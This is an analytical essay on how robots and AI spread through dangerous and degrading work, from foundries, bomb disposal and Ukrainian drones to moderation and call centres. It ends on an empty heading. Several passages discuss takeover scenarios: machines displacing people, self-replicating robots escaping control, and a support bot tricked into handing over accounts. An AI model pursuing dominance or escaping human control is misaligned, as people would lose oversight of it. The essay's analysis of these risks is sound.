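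Humanoid robot shipments have grown quickly in 2026, but the counts disagree. Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, reports only about half as many for the first half of the year as a Chinese industry group claims for China alone. 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reports the Chinese figure and warns that the group did not disclose how it counted. Shipment counts are also weak evidence of useful work. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* (2026) relays a Counterpoint Research estimate of more than 38,000 shipments in the first nine months, with theme parks, shops and public venues accounting for most of the third-quarter growth.

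The best-documented job for a humanoid is at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO, where a robot called Digit moves plastic crates, or totes. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an analysis for investors, reports that Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes there since 2024, and that its maker, Agility Robotics, lists three robots at GXO. If three robots worked there throughout, each moved around fifty totes per working day, which a person could probably do in under an hour. The published total is a minimum, so the true rate may be higher. GXO has agreed to use Digit at two more sites, and this repeat order is evidence that humanoids are entering a niche. But GXO's chief executive says the company has not yet made a return on its humanoids and expects one in a couple of years, so the niche is still unproven.

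Income from earlier robots has not paid for this one either. Agility reported revenue of $174,362 for the first half of 2026, while its stock-market listing in November raised about $465 million. Investors are funding the widening step in advance, so it can happen faster than under Moravec's plan, but it could stop if they lose patience. Unitree, a Chinese company, is closer to his pattern because it sold robot dogs before it made humanoids. It shipped 5,511 humanoids in 2025.

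Moravec said in 1999 that if robots had enough computing power to match a whole brain and still lacked some human or animal skill, he would be wrong to assume that power was the main obstacle. By his figures, robots now have that much power, yet they still lack the skill to do housework. This does not show that brains have some ability computers lack, as he thought such a failure might. His estimate of the brain's power may be too low, and robots also need good hands and a great deal of practice. Companies are buying humanoids to collect training data, which suggests that practice is a large part of what is missing.

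### Reasoning before housework

Moravec knew that reasoning is easier to automate than seeing and moving, a contrast researchers now call Moravec's paradox. In 1993 he pointed out that computers could play chess at grandmaster level, but roboticists could build only a complex and unreliable machine to move the pieces. He explained that perception and movement had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract thought over perhaps less than 100,000.

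He nevertheless forecast that robots would master physical work first. According to Case, he pictured the workforce as a triangle, with low-paid jobs along the base and elite ones at the top. Robots would enter at the bottom and push people upwards until they had no higher jobs left to move into. Software would keep improving at abstract reasoning in the meantime, but machines would combine that reasoning with a broad understanding of the world only in the fourth generation, after robots had learned how physical things behave.

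Language models learned from text instead. By December 2026, software without a body could hold conversations, write programs and prove theorems, while humanoid robots were still in trials, moving boxes. Abilities that Moravec expected in later generations of robots have arrived before those he expected in the first. Engineers already train robots in simulation, and robots can follow spoken instructions, but nobody can yet buy a robot that will reliably do almost any chore.

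Case had objected to the triangle in 2000. He wrote that automation was already taking work from middle managers and skilled production workers, and leaving people the jobs that were too complex for a machine or not worth building one to do. Moravec made a similar point that December. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) opens with the possibility that computers will soon handle most information while people still do construction, repair and cleaning.

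This reversal weakens the argument's first step. General ability came from software that went straight into office work, which many people want to keep. It did not develop from spot welders or vacuum cleaners, and their sales did not fund it. Machines might still become dominant, but unwanted jobs now look like one of several possible starting points, and perhaps not the most important.

The order of automation also affects whether machines gain control of decisions before they become independent of people. The *Wired* interview describes a company automating from the bottom up, beginning with the assembly line and ending with management. In the reverse order, software could take over the planning while people still repaired the power lines and unloaded the trucks. Machines would then make many of the decisions but could not persist without people, and those doing the physical work would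 be more like Butler's machine-tenders than Moravec's pensioners.

The change of order probably makes his controls harder to develop. Under Moravec's schedule, people would have had about thirty years of experience with machines comparable to lizards, mice and monkeys before they had to write laws for minds that could reason about loopholes. People now have to write such rules with much less practice. Robots' physical abilities may not lag for long, because he expected reasoning machines to design better robots, and software can start designing them without a body.

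### Heirs or competitors

Moravec welcomed the outcome. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he calls future machines "mind children" and says that people should give them every advantage, and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He told Platt that robots would no more mean humanity's extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. They could survive disasters that biological people could not, such as the impact of a large comet. People would adopt them by choice, buying first a cleaning robot, then one that learned, then one that seemed to understand them.

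Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems and at the time its chief scientist, was horrified by Moravec's predictions. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quotes a passage from *Robot* which argues that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Robots would then displace people as North American mammals displaced the marsupials of South America. Moravec thought taxes could prevent this, perhaps for a long while. Joy calls the passage "a textbook dystopia". He worried most about self-replication because, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a robot that can copy itself may quickly get out of control.

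Joy also warns that small advances, each sensible by itself, can add up to great power and great danger. This is a good answer to Moravec's point about choice, because a person who buys a vacuum cleaner has not agreed to let machines developed from it take over the Earth, and no one in Moravec's forecast ever asks the buyers whether they agree to that.

Another problem with the comparison with children is that parents can hope their children will share some of their values partly because they bring them up. In Moravec's forecast, nobody brings up the "wild" machines that come to dominate, and they have rewritten themselves many times in competition with one another. They might keep some human values out of habit or concern for their reputations, but by then people would be unable to ensure it.

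## Dangerous work: robots in foundries, bomb disposal and war

The first industrial robot started in a job that could maim people. In 1961 General Motors installed a Unimate, a 4,000-pound hydraulic arm, at its Ternstedt division plant in Ewing, New Jersey. The arm unloaded a die-casting press, which forces molten metal into a mould, according to The Henry Ford's museum record *Robot, First Unimate Robot Ever Installed on an Assembly Line, 1961*. Weber (2011), in *Happy 'Big 5-0' Robot!*, adds that it dropped red-hot door handles, gearshift knobs and light fittings into pools of cooling liquid. People who had handled such castings risked being poisoned by fumes or losing a limb, according to History of Information's *George Devol Invents Unimate, the First Industrial Robot*.

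Unimation, the robot's maker, had spent $5 million developing it and sold the first one for $25,000. An account of the company hosted by EPFL, a Swiss technical university, puts the loss on that sale at $35,000, so the robot probably cost about $60,000 to build. Three years later, General Motors ordered 66 Unimates for a new plant at Lordstown, Ohio, which was better evidence of a niche. The original robot worked nearly around the clock for more than ten years. People further down the same line still trimmed and buffed the castings by hand.

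Robots then spread to other factory work. Ayres and Miller (1981), in *The Impacts of Industrial Robots*, estimate that the United States had 200 robots in 1970 and 4,000 in 1980. Robots had done best at spot welding, followed by loading forges, presses and machine tools, spray painting, stacking pallets and heat treatment. Many of these jobs were hot, noisy or bad for the lungs. They were also repetitive, so an engineer could specify every movement in advance. Assembly was safer but mostly beyond the robots of 1981, which could not pick the right part out of a mixed bin. They also could not do the deadliest jobs, such as logging and fishing, where the work keeps changing.

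### When a robot pays for itself

A robot is worth buying if its price and upkeep come to less than the human work it replaces:

P + U × T < (W + D + I) × T

Here P is the price of the installed, working robot, U is a year's upkeep and T is the robot's life in years. W is a year's wages, D is the extra pay for danger and I is what injuries cost the employer in a year.

Suppose a robot costs $65,000. The Boston Consulting Group advises budgeting at least three times the robot's price, or $195,000, because the buyer also needs grippers, sensors and engineering, according to the trade publication The Robot Report. The Association for Advancing Automation's *ROI Robot System Value Calculator* assumes that maintenance costs 5% of the purchase price each year. Adding some electricity brings annual upkeep to about $11,000. Over ten years, the robot costs about $305,000, or $30,500 a year.

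Now suppose that a factory worker earns $25,000 a year. In the foundry, the employer also pays $3,000 extra for the danger and $5,000 for injuries. In the packing room there is no danger money, and injuries cost $1,000. If the robot does the work of one person on each shift, and its upkeep does not rise with use, the sums look like this:

| Job | Human work, per year | Robot, per year | Time to recover the price |
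|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry, one shift | $33,000 | $30,500 | 8.9 years |
| Packing, one shift | $26,000 | $30,500 | 13 years, longer than the robot lasts |
| Foundry, three shifts | $99,000 | $30,500 | 2.2 years |
| Packing, three shifts | $78,000 | $30,500 | 2.9 years |

On a single shift, the robot pays for itself in the foundry but not in the packing room, because foundry work is more dangerous. Even so, few firms will wait nearly nine years to get their money back. With three shifts, the robot pays for itself quickly in both places, and automating a safe job done day and night is a far better investment than automating a dangerous one done only by day. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever wages are much larger than danger money and injury costs, as they are in most factory jobs.

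In 1981 Ayres and Miller asked 19 firms that used robots and 19 that were considering them to rank their motives. Both groups put lower labour costs first, by a wide margin. Getting rid of dangerous jobs came second among users and third among prospective buyers, and complying with safety regulations came seventh for both. Several users said the investment would not pay without a dramatic cut in direct labour, so danger alone was seldom enough to justify buying a robot. The survey was small, but it covered members of an industry association, who might have been expected to play up safety, so the ranking is probably fair.

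### How a cheaper robot finds its next job

Makers of many products find that unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Economists call this a learning curve and write it as

cost of the nth unit = cost of the first × n^(−b)

where a larger b means faster learning. If b is about 0.15, each doubling cuts the cost by 10%. In the example, two doublings would reduce the installed price from $195,000 to about $158,000. The robot would then cost just under $25,000 a year, and packing on a single shift would become worth automating. Sales to foundries would thus have paid for the experience that makes the packing robot affordable, which is the widening step in its simplest form.

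In this example, the foundry gets robots two doublings earlier than the safe workplace because its work is dangerous. When the American robot population grew from 200 to 4,000 in the 1970s, two doublings took about five years. At that rate, robots would have taken the dangerous job first and the safe one roughly five years later, within the decade.

Real prices allow a rough check on the 10% figure. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values a year's installations at $16.7 billion. If this refers to the 542,076 robots that Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, counts for 2024, the average robot cost about $31,000. The first Unimate's $25,000 would be about $270,000 in today's money, so the price has fallen to around a ninth. Going from one robot to several million takes about 22 doublings, so the price fell by roughly 10% with each one.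 The estimate ignores how much better the robots have become and leaves out installation, which probably gets cheaper more slowly because engineers have to adapt each system to its factory.

The world now has 5 million industrial robots in operation, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). China installed 354,000 of the roughly 600,000 robots that factories added in 2025. The federation expects yearly installations to reach 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. It now counts about one robot for every 66 manufacturing employees worldwide, and more than one for every ten in South Korea. In the United States in 1981, there was about one for every 3,000 production workers.

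Danger is a poor predictor of where these robots went. In Müller's figures for 2024, electronics came first with 128,899 new robots, just ahead of the car industry with 126,088. Makers of metal goods and machinery, where more of the hot and heavy work is, installed 88,777. Assembling circuit boards is fiddly and dull but rarely causes serious injury. Electronics firms make huge numbers of nearly identical products, which suits robots because they must repeat a task many times to justify their cost.

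Industrial robots took on a wider range of jobs as a product line, but individual robots usually did not. Industrial users told Ayres and Miller that a particular robot most often stayed with one application, although engineers could in principle reprogram it. The same basic arm now welds, paints and packs because many people have designed grippers, written programs and rearranged factories to suit it. It still can't start doing useful work in an unfamiliar workshop on its own. Industrial robots show that machines can spread to many kinds of work without general ability, provided that people adapt the machines and the workplaces.

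### Fewer injuries, and fewer jobs in some places

Robots seem to make work safer. In *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022) compared injury rates in American local labour markets with more and less exposure to robots, using records that the safety regulator collected from about 80,000 workplaces a year between 2005 and 2011. An extra 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers (one standard deviation) was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 1.8). Among manufacturers, the fall was 1.75.

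Taken literally, the headline result means that each robot prevented about nine injuries a year, which is hard to believe. The number is probably so high because the robot figure averages over everyone who works in an area, while the injury records come from hazardous workplaces, where robots are concentrated. If factory workers were a tenth of the workforce and had all the robots, the manufacturing result would come to between one and two injuries per robot, which is still a lot. In an earlier draft, Gihleb and colleagues report no effect in sectors with little exposure to robots, which makes it less likely that workplaces were getting safer everywhere. The study also measures injuries per worker, so a smaller workforce alone would not explain the fall.

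They estimate that the robots added over these years saved $1.69 billion a year in injury costs, only about 1% of what work injuries cost the country in 2019. Workers and the public bear some of the cost of injuries, so employers have less reason to buy robots than the total savings suggest.

In the same areas, an increase of one standard deviation in robot exposure raised deaths from drugs and alcohol by 10.5% and the number of days on which people described their mental health as poor by 14.9%. Suicides did not change significantly. Gihleb and colleagues attribute this harm to fear of losing work and pressure on jobs. They found no such harm in Germany, where physically demanding work and disability both declined slightly among workers more exposed to robots. People who are glad to lose a dangerous task may still be much worse off if they also lose the wage.

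China's experience suggests that robots often make dangerous jobs safer without eliminating them. VoxDev's *How robots have improved worker safety in China* (2025) summarises a study by Luo and colleagues of Chinese cities from 2013 to 2019, when the country's stock of robots grew almost sixfold. Most of the improvement in safety came from better conditions within the same occupations, and less than 2% came from people leaving employment. The study attributes a 71% decline in deaths to robots, although the death rate fell by only 51%. This estimate is probably too high, since China was also tightening its safety rules, but the finding about occupations does not depend on the exact size of the effect.

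The best-known study of robots' effect on jobs and wages, published in 2020 by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, also compared American commuting zones, areas within which people live and work. They predicted the number of robots in each zone from its mix of industries, using robot adoption in Europe as a guide to technical progress so that a local slump or boom in America would not distort the result. One more robot per 1,000 workers reduced the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. Brookings' *Keeping workers safe in the automation revolution* gives their estimate of manufacturing jobs lost between 1990 and 2014 as 420,000 to 720,000. Even the higher figure is only about half a percent of American employment, though the losses were concentrated in certain towns.

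Other economists have found smaller effects or none. Gihleb and colleagues cite Graetz and Michaels, who studied 17 countries, and Dauth and colleagues, who studied Germany. Neither team detected a significant effect on total employment. In Germany, new jobs in services made up for those lost in manufacturing. Factory workers mostly stayed, sometimes after retraining, while young people starting their careers went elsewhere. Research on China, by contrast, agrees with the American result. A study of 37 countries found that robots reduced routine manual work as a share of employment. So robots fairly reliably change which jobs exist, but whether they reduce the number of jobs seems to depend on the country, and perhaps on how easily its workers can move.

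Acemoglu, Restrepo and Claire Lelarge later studied individual French firms. Those that bought robots tended to add workers, while their competitors lost more jobs than the buyers gained. Managers therefore have the same reason to copy a rival as Butler's mill owners had, whatever happens to total employment.

Ayres and Miller thought it conceivable that robots would replace almost all machine operators in American manufacturing by 2025. They have not come close.

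### Bomb disposal

If danger were enough to make machines spread and improve, bomb-disposal robots should have done so first, because walking up to a bomb is more dangerous than any factory job.

The British Army had a bomb-disposal robot in 1972. Bomb-disposal officers were dying in Northern Ireland, and Lieutenant-Colonel Peter Miller adapted the chassis of an electric wheelbarrow so that an operator could hook a suspected car bomb from a distance and tow it away. Later versions of the Wheelbarrow, as the army called it, had tracks, cameras and a device that fired a jet of water to break up a bomb before it could go off. American forces bought several thousand small robots for similar work in Iraq and Afghanistan, including iRobot's PackBot.

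The machines found a few new uses. PackBots entered the damaged reactor buildings at Fukushima in 2011 to measure radiation. In 2016, police in Dallas used a bomb-disposal robot to carry an explosive to a gunman and kill him. But four decades after the Wheelbarrow, people still steered nearly all of these robots, and there were thousands of them, compared with over a million robots in factories.

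One reason is that the market is small. Few organisations deal with bombs, and most need only a handful of robots, so manufacturers gain experience slowly. Every bomb is also different, and its maker may have designed it to kill whoever tries to disarm it. A mistake could destroy a street, which is far more damage than a welding robot does when it spoils a car door.

A more general reason is that remote control already solves the problem. An operator using a cable or radio from 100 metres away, behind a wall, avoids nearly all the danger. Making the robot operate without a person would save an hour of wages, which hardly matters compared with the harm an error could do. People usually build machines that need no operator to save on wages or because operators are scarce, rather than to keep people safe.

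iRobot's history illustrates the difference. The company made both the PackBot and the Roomba vacuum cleaner. The soldiers' robot could climb stairs and had a person watching through its camera. The Roomba did a safe and tedious job for people who would never have paid someone to steer it, so it had to manage without an operator, and iRobot sold millions. In 2016, with the large American deployments in Iraq and Afghanistan over, the company sold its military business and kept the vacuum cleaners.

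### Ukraine

In the war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the work was extremely dangerous and the market for drones was enormous. Ukrainian officials said the country produced more than 2 million drones in 2024, about four times the number of industrial robots installed in all the world's factories that year. The comparison favors the drones, since many were flying bombs that worked only once and most had a human pilot. The most common attack drone was a small quadcopter costing a few hundred dollars, flown by a pilot wearing video goggles.

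Commanders decide whether to buy a robot much as factories do, but they count lives saved instead of wages. They want to hit the enemy without losing soldiers they cannot replace, so a cheap machine is worth buying if it spares one person a walk to the front. Competition also pushes armies harder than it pushes firms. A factory that declines to buy a robot merely earns less, but an army whose enemy has drones cannot safely go without them, even if both sides would be better off with none. This leaves governments little room to slow down.

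Soldiers first used air drones mainly to find targets and correct artillery fire, but soon also used them to drop grenades, crash into vehicles, lay mines, deliver supplies and bring down other drones. Ground robots followed, largely because the air drones had made the roads near the front so deadly. They mainly carried ammunition, food and water forward and brought the wounded back, though some also laid mines or carried machine guns. In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using only ground robots and drones. In July 2025 the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its machines with no Ukrainian infantry present. Both reports come from the units themselves, which had good reason to advertise a success, but they describe machines assaulting positions and taking prisoners, which bomb-disposal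 robots never did.

Ukraine also built something like a market to choose among designs. Units earned points for hits they confirmed on video, and could spend them on drones and other equipment in a government-run online shop. A design that worked attracted more orders, so its maker could produce more of it, while Russian jamming could make another useless within months. Soldiers and officials were domesticating these machines faster than any car factory could, though the enemy strongly influenced which designs were useful to choose.

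Remote control is less effective in war than in bomb disposal, because an enemy can jam the radio link and can find and attack the pilot. Each attack drone also needs a trained operator, and Ukraine was short of soldiers. Both sides responded to jamming by trailing a thin optical fibre behind the drone, sometimes for ten kilometres or more, which kept the human pilot in charge. They also fitted drones with software that could keep tracking a target over the last few hundred metres after the signal failed. A drone using this software completes its attack when nobody can call it back. This loss of control is narrow, since it lasts only seconds and a person has usually picked the target. But it came about because the link to the pilot was the weak point, and better jamming will push designers to automate more.

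These machines were still far from independent. Ground robots got stuck in mud and lost their connections, and people had to load them, repair them and build the next ones. Demand may also fall after the war, as demand for the PackBot did when the American campaigns shrank. Manufacturers would then need civilian buyers, who judge robots by their financial cost.

The cheap attack drone grew out of a hobby and consumer electronics. Its goggles and fast, light frame came from drone racing, and mass production of phones and camera drones for millions of buyers had already brought down the price of its motors, batteries, cameras and chips. This gave soldiers in Ukraine a machine they could afford to lose. The technology spread there from harmless uses to deadly work, the opposite of the order in which the argument begins.

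## Degrading work: content moderation, call centres and language models

Content moderators check social media posts and remove those that break the law or the platform's rules. A bomb-disposal officer who steers a robot from behind a wall is fairly safe, but distance does not protect moderators, because the harm comes from looking at the posts. An employer can spare people this work only by letting software decide which posts to remove.

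Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, interviewed Lynda Ouazar, who worked for TikTok for three years and saw a great deal of pornography, along with terrorism, rape, child sexual exploitation, self-harm and cruelty to animals. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. In Kenya, the psychiatrist Ian Kanyanya diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook for a contractor, and rated most of the cases severe. That is a large number for one contractor, although the people diagnosed were suing the company and had volunteered for assessment, so the disorder is probably less common among moderators overall.

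Data labelling is a related job in which people attach descriptions to examples so that a program can learn from them. They may draw boxes around pedestrians in photographs, choose the better of two chatbot answers, or mark passages of text as violent. Most of this work is dull, but people who label abusive material see much the same things as moderators.

### How much moderation software does

TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated detection, according to Elton. IT-Online reports that in the first quarter TikTok removed 184 million videos, about 0.5% of all uploads, and later restored 8.8 million. So nearly 5% of those removals were probably mistakes, and the true share may be higher, since some people never appeal.

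The 97% is a share of removals and is a poor guide to how many hours people work. Software handles the obvious cases. That left about six million videos for people in the first quarter, probably including many of the hardest to judge, and people also watch videos that turn out to be allowed. TikTok says in its *Terms of Service Report* for California that it still has thousands of trust and safety staff. But in August 2025 it announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London, and some of those it dismissed are fighting the decision.

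Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in March that it would rely less on outside contractors. These have included Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which cites the Financial Times, by the summer language models had taken over half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers. Meta wants to reach 90% for certain types of content by the end of 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, presents this as a plan to replace 90% of the staff, which is a much larger claim.

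People at Meta will still rule on appeals against account closures and decide what to report to the police. Moderation is low-status work, but it determines what billions of people may publish, so automating it also transfers those decisions from people to machines.

The savings would reach billions of dollars a year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta denies that cost is the reason and points to tests in which its models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the Guardian the systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that users find it harder to get a wrong decision reversed. Both accounts could be true, because an average can hide poor results in less widely spoken languages, and a mistake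 does more damage when the team that would have corrected it has gone.

In its announcement, Meta lists "repetitive reviews of graphic content" among the jobs better suited to technology, but does not mention moderators' health. The rest of the announcement is about speed, accuracy and scams. The factory director in Čapek's play advertised his robots in much the same way.

Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, reports that the platforms laid off hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain, turning to AI but also moving part of the work elsewhere. Moving a job to a cheaper country saves wages, but someone still has to look at the pictures.

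### Degrading jobs that AI created

People have to read or watch abuse to build a system that recognises it. In 2021 OpenAI hired a contractor in Kenya, Sama, to label passages describing child abuse, murder and torture. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter to help keep such text out of its products, including ChatGPT. The workers earned less than $2 an hour, according to a Time investigation cited in RMIT's *The Repost* (2026).

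A trained filter can check any number of posts, so a few months of labelling can in principle replace years of moderation. But more labelling is needed whenever a platform adds a language or people find a new way to evade the rules. AI companies have therefore created degrading jobs while automating others, and nobody has reliably counted both.

These newer jobs have proved insecure too. In February 2026 Meta abruptly ended a contract, and more than 1,000 Kenyan annotators lost their work. RMIT also reports that AI companies are replacing basic labellers with specialists, and that advertisements for annotators with PhDs are now fairly common. Once models can make the easy distinctions, improving them requires people with more specialised knowledge. This specialist work is better paid and less degrading, but it goes to different people.

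### Call centres

Call-centre work has low status in rich countries, and people leave it quickly. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, puts turnover in American centres at 30% to 45% a year. At that rate, a centre can shrink considerably just by not replacing people who leave. Many centres in the Philippines serve foreign customers. *AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next* (Guanzon, 2026) describes low wages and demanding shifts there. Workers use AI to reply faster and improve their grammar, and worry that it will replace them.

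Yet for more than a decade these jobs were one of the most reliable ways into formal office work in poorer countries, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 analysis by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. Whether people want a job depends on what else they could get. Revelio Labs found that of the former call-centre workers in middle-income countries who moved to other jobs, only 10.8% went into technical support, customer success or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

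Revelio Labs puts global call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarterly readings, but in none of the previous 62, which go back to 2009. The decline started in rich countries. In the United States, the number of customer service representatives fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to official figures in Contact Center Pipeline.

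Philippine contact centres and related business services, meanwhile, added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and employed 1.68 million, according to industry figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Employment can fall worldwide while it grows in one country. If the world had ten million call-centre workers at the peak, a number chosen only for illustration, a 5.3% fall would be 530,000 jobs, and 60,000 new ones in the Philippines would offset little of it. Some of the growth may come from the decline elsewhere, because firms can save money by moving calls abroad as well as by automating them. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers* gives monthly pay of $243 to $1,948 in the Philippines and about $2,866 in the United States.

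AI can also increase the demand for calls. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, explains the Philippine growth by the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. If each call costs less, companies may offer more support to more customers. What happens to jobs depends on which grows faster:

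change in employment = change in calls that people handle ÷ change in calls per worker

The Straits Times cites a 2025 finding that AI assistance helped support workers solve 15% more problems per hour. If that gain held everywhere, a 5.3% fall in employment would mean that people were handling about 9% more work (0.947 × 1.15 ≈ 1.09), and a 4% rise would mean nearly 20% more. So the Jevons effect could be real in both places but large enough to protect jobs in only one.

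The two sources still do not fully agree. Revelio Labs finds that call-centre employment has stalled or declined in middle-income countries since ChatGPT appeared, while other office work there has grown. It estimates employment largely from online professional profiles, and the Philippine figure includes business services that involve no calls. The Philippine boom may also be fading. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that revenue is still rising while job growth slows, and the outsourcing industry has lowered its best-case figure for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million.

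Slok also cites falling unemployment in the Philippines and India as evidence against displacement. This evidence is weak because outsourcing employs only about one in 25 Filipino workers, so job gains in farming or construction could easily hide losses in outsourcing.

### Why the calls have not all gone

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that customer support jobs would be "totally gone", as Sellers (2026) recalls in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*. That has not happened so far, despite the potential savings. *Where will call center workers go*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a call costs $2 to $10 with a person and predicts that it will cost pennies with an AI agent. It attributes the delay to inadequate technology and customers' preference for people, and notes that some companies dismissed staff and soon rehired them. In 2025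 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a plan to replace 45 call-centre workers with a voice bot and admitted it still needed them.

Another obstacle is fraud by callers. The AI support assistant that Meta released worldwide in March 2026 can reset passwords and usually responds within five seconds. By June, according to Hutchinson, hackers had tricked Meta's support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts. Human agents can be tricked too, but a trick that works on one copy of a program is likely to work on all of them. As in bomb disposal, the harm from an error can matter more than the wages that automation saves.

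### What the same technology can do elsewhere

Language models now do much more than answer support calls, and two measures give an idea of how much more. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, consists of 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, including animated videos, architectural plans and data analysis. An AI agent gets the same brief and files that the freelancer had. Human judges then compare the two results, and the score is the share of projects in which the judges think a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

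The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%, and that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, a sixteenfold rise in 13 months. That score does not mean that AI could replace 41% of freelancers, because a client would still have to find out which projects had failed, and the index leaves out work that requires talking to the client along the way.

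METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. Its researchers time skilled people on many tasks, most of them in software, and have the model attempt each one. They then fit a curve that can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, because when t equals h the chance is one half. It measures the difficulty of the task in human time, and the model itself may finish much sooner.

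The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months takes nearly five doublings, or one every 4.2 months, which roughly agrees with METR's doubling time even though the tasks changed.

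Most employers need a model to succeed more than half the time. If b is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours and 99.7% of the time on five-minute tasks. Many support calls last about five minutes, so call centres would have closed already if length were the main difficulty. METR's tasks have checkable answers, and nobody in them tries to deceive the model. A short conversation with an angry or dishonest customer may be harder to automate than three days of programming.

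AI companies have automated their own work quickly. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing cited in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level, though its usefulness is unlikely to have grown as much. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Such research is among the best-paid and most sought-after work in the world, yet AI came to lead about a quarter of it at one company within months, while call centres lost about a twentieth of their jobs in more than two years.

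### General before the niche

Software that does programmers' work did not develop from software that does moderators' work, contrary to the argument that machines start in unwanted jobs and expand from there. For years, platforms used narrower programs to detect spam, nudity and abuse. These programs had a secure niche and large budgets, but they never expanded into other jobs. The Decoder notes that they struggled with satire and changing language. Language models, which came from research on predicting text of every kind, eventually took over much of the work these programs could not do.

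OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could already write advertisements, answer questions and produce simple programs. One of the first successful products built on this technology was GitHub Copilot, which began suggesting code to programmers in 2021. Its use in content moderation and customer support came at about the same time or later. Meta announced its AI support assistant and moderation tools together in March 2026, and did not need revenue from either one to develop the other.

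A general AI system changes which work is worth automating first. Suppose an AI does for $5 what takes a person an hour. An employer who pays a labeller $3 an hour gains nothing by switching, while one who pays a programmer $75 saves $70. Programming also suits machines because a test can show at once whether a program works, whereas content moderators have no comparable test for whether a joke is a threat. Since degrading work is often badly paid, employers who use a general system have reason to leave much of it until later.

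Even the idea that automating unwanted jobs meets less resistance looks doubtful. Moderators in London are fighting to keep work that exposes them to terrorism and rape, presumably because they need the wage. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the writer Charles Arthur, who observes that people disapprove when moderation traumatises workers, but also complain about lost jobs and accountability when AI does it instead.

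The niche claim still holds in a weaker form. AI companies still need customers who pay more than the systems cost to run, and eventually enough of them to cover training. But the income comes from thousands of kinds of work, so a failure in one hardly matters. A ban on AI moderators, for example, would not have stopped companies from building AI programmers. Expanding into new kinds of work is also much cheaper, because a language model may need only instructions and access to the right files to do a new office job, whereas a factory robot needs new grippers and a rearranged workplace.

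This makes the early part of the path to dominance easier than Moravec expected. In the invented example with six probabilities, treating entry, widening and general ability as certain raises the overall chance from about 0.10 to 0.15. But language models have become general mainly at work done on a computer. To persist without people, machines would also have to do physical work, such as mining copper, repairing electrical transformers and replacing their own chips.

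## An economy of workers that can be copied

A company that has trained a language model can run as many copies as it can buy or rent chips for, and each copy starts with all the skills of the original. A human worker takes about twenty years to raise and educate. Firms can order more buildings and machines when it is profitable, but they cannot order more people, and this scarcity has helped keep wages up. If software could do most jobs, factories could in effect produce labour by making chips, and a human worker's pay would depend on the cost of another copy.

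### The lawyer who agrees to a copy

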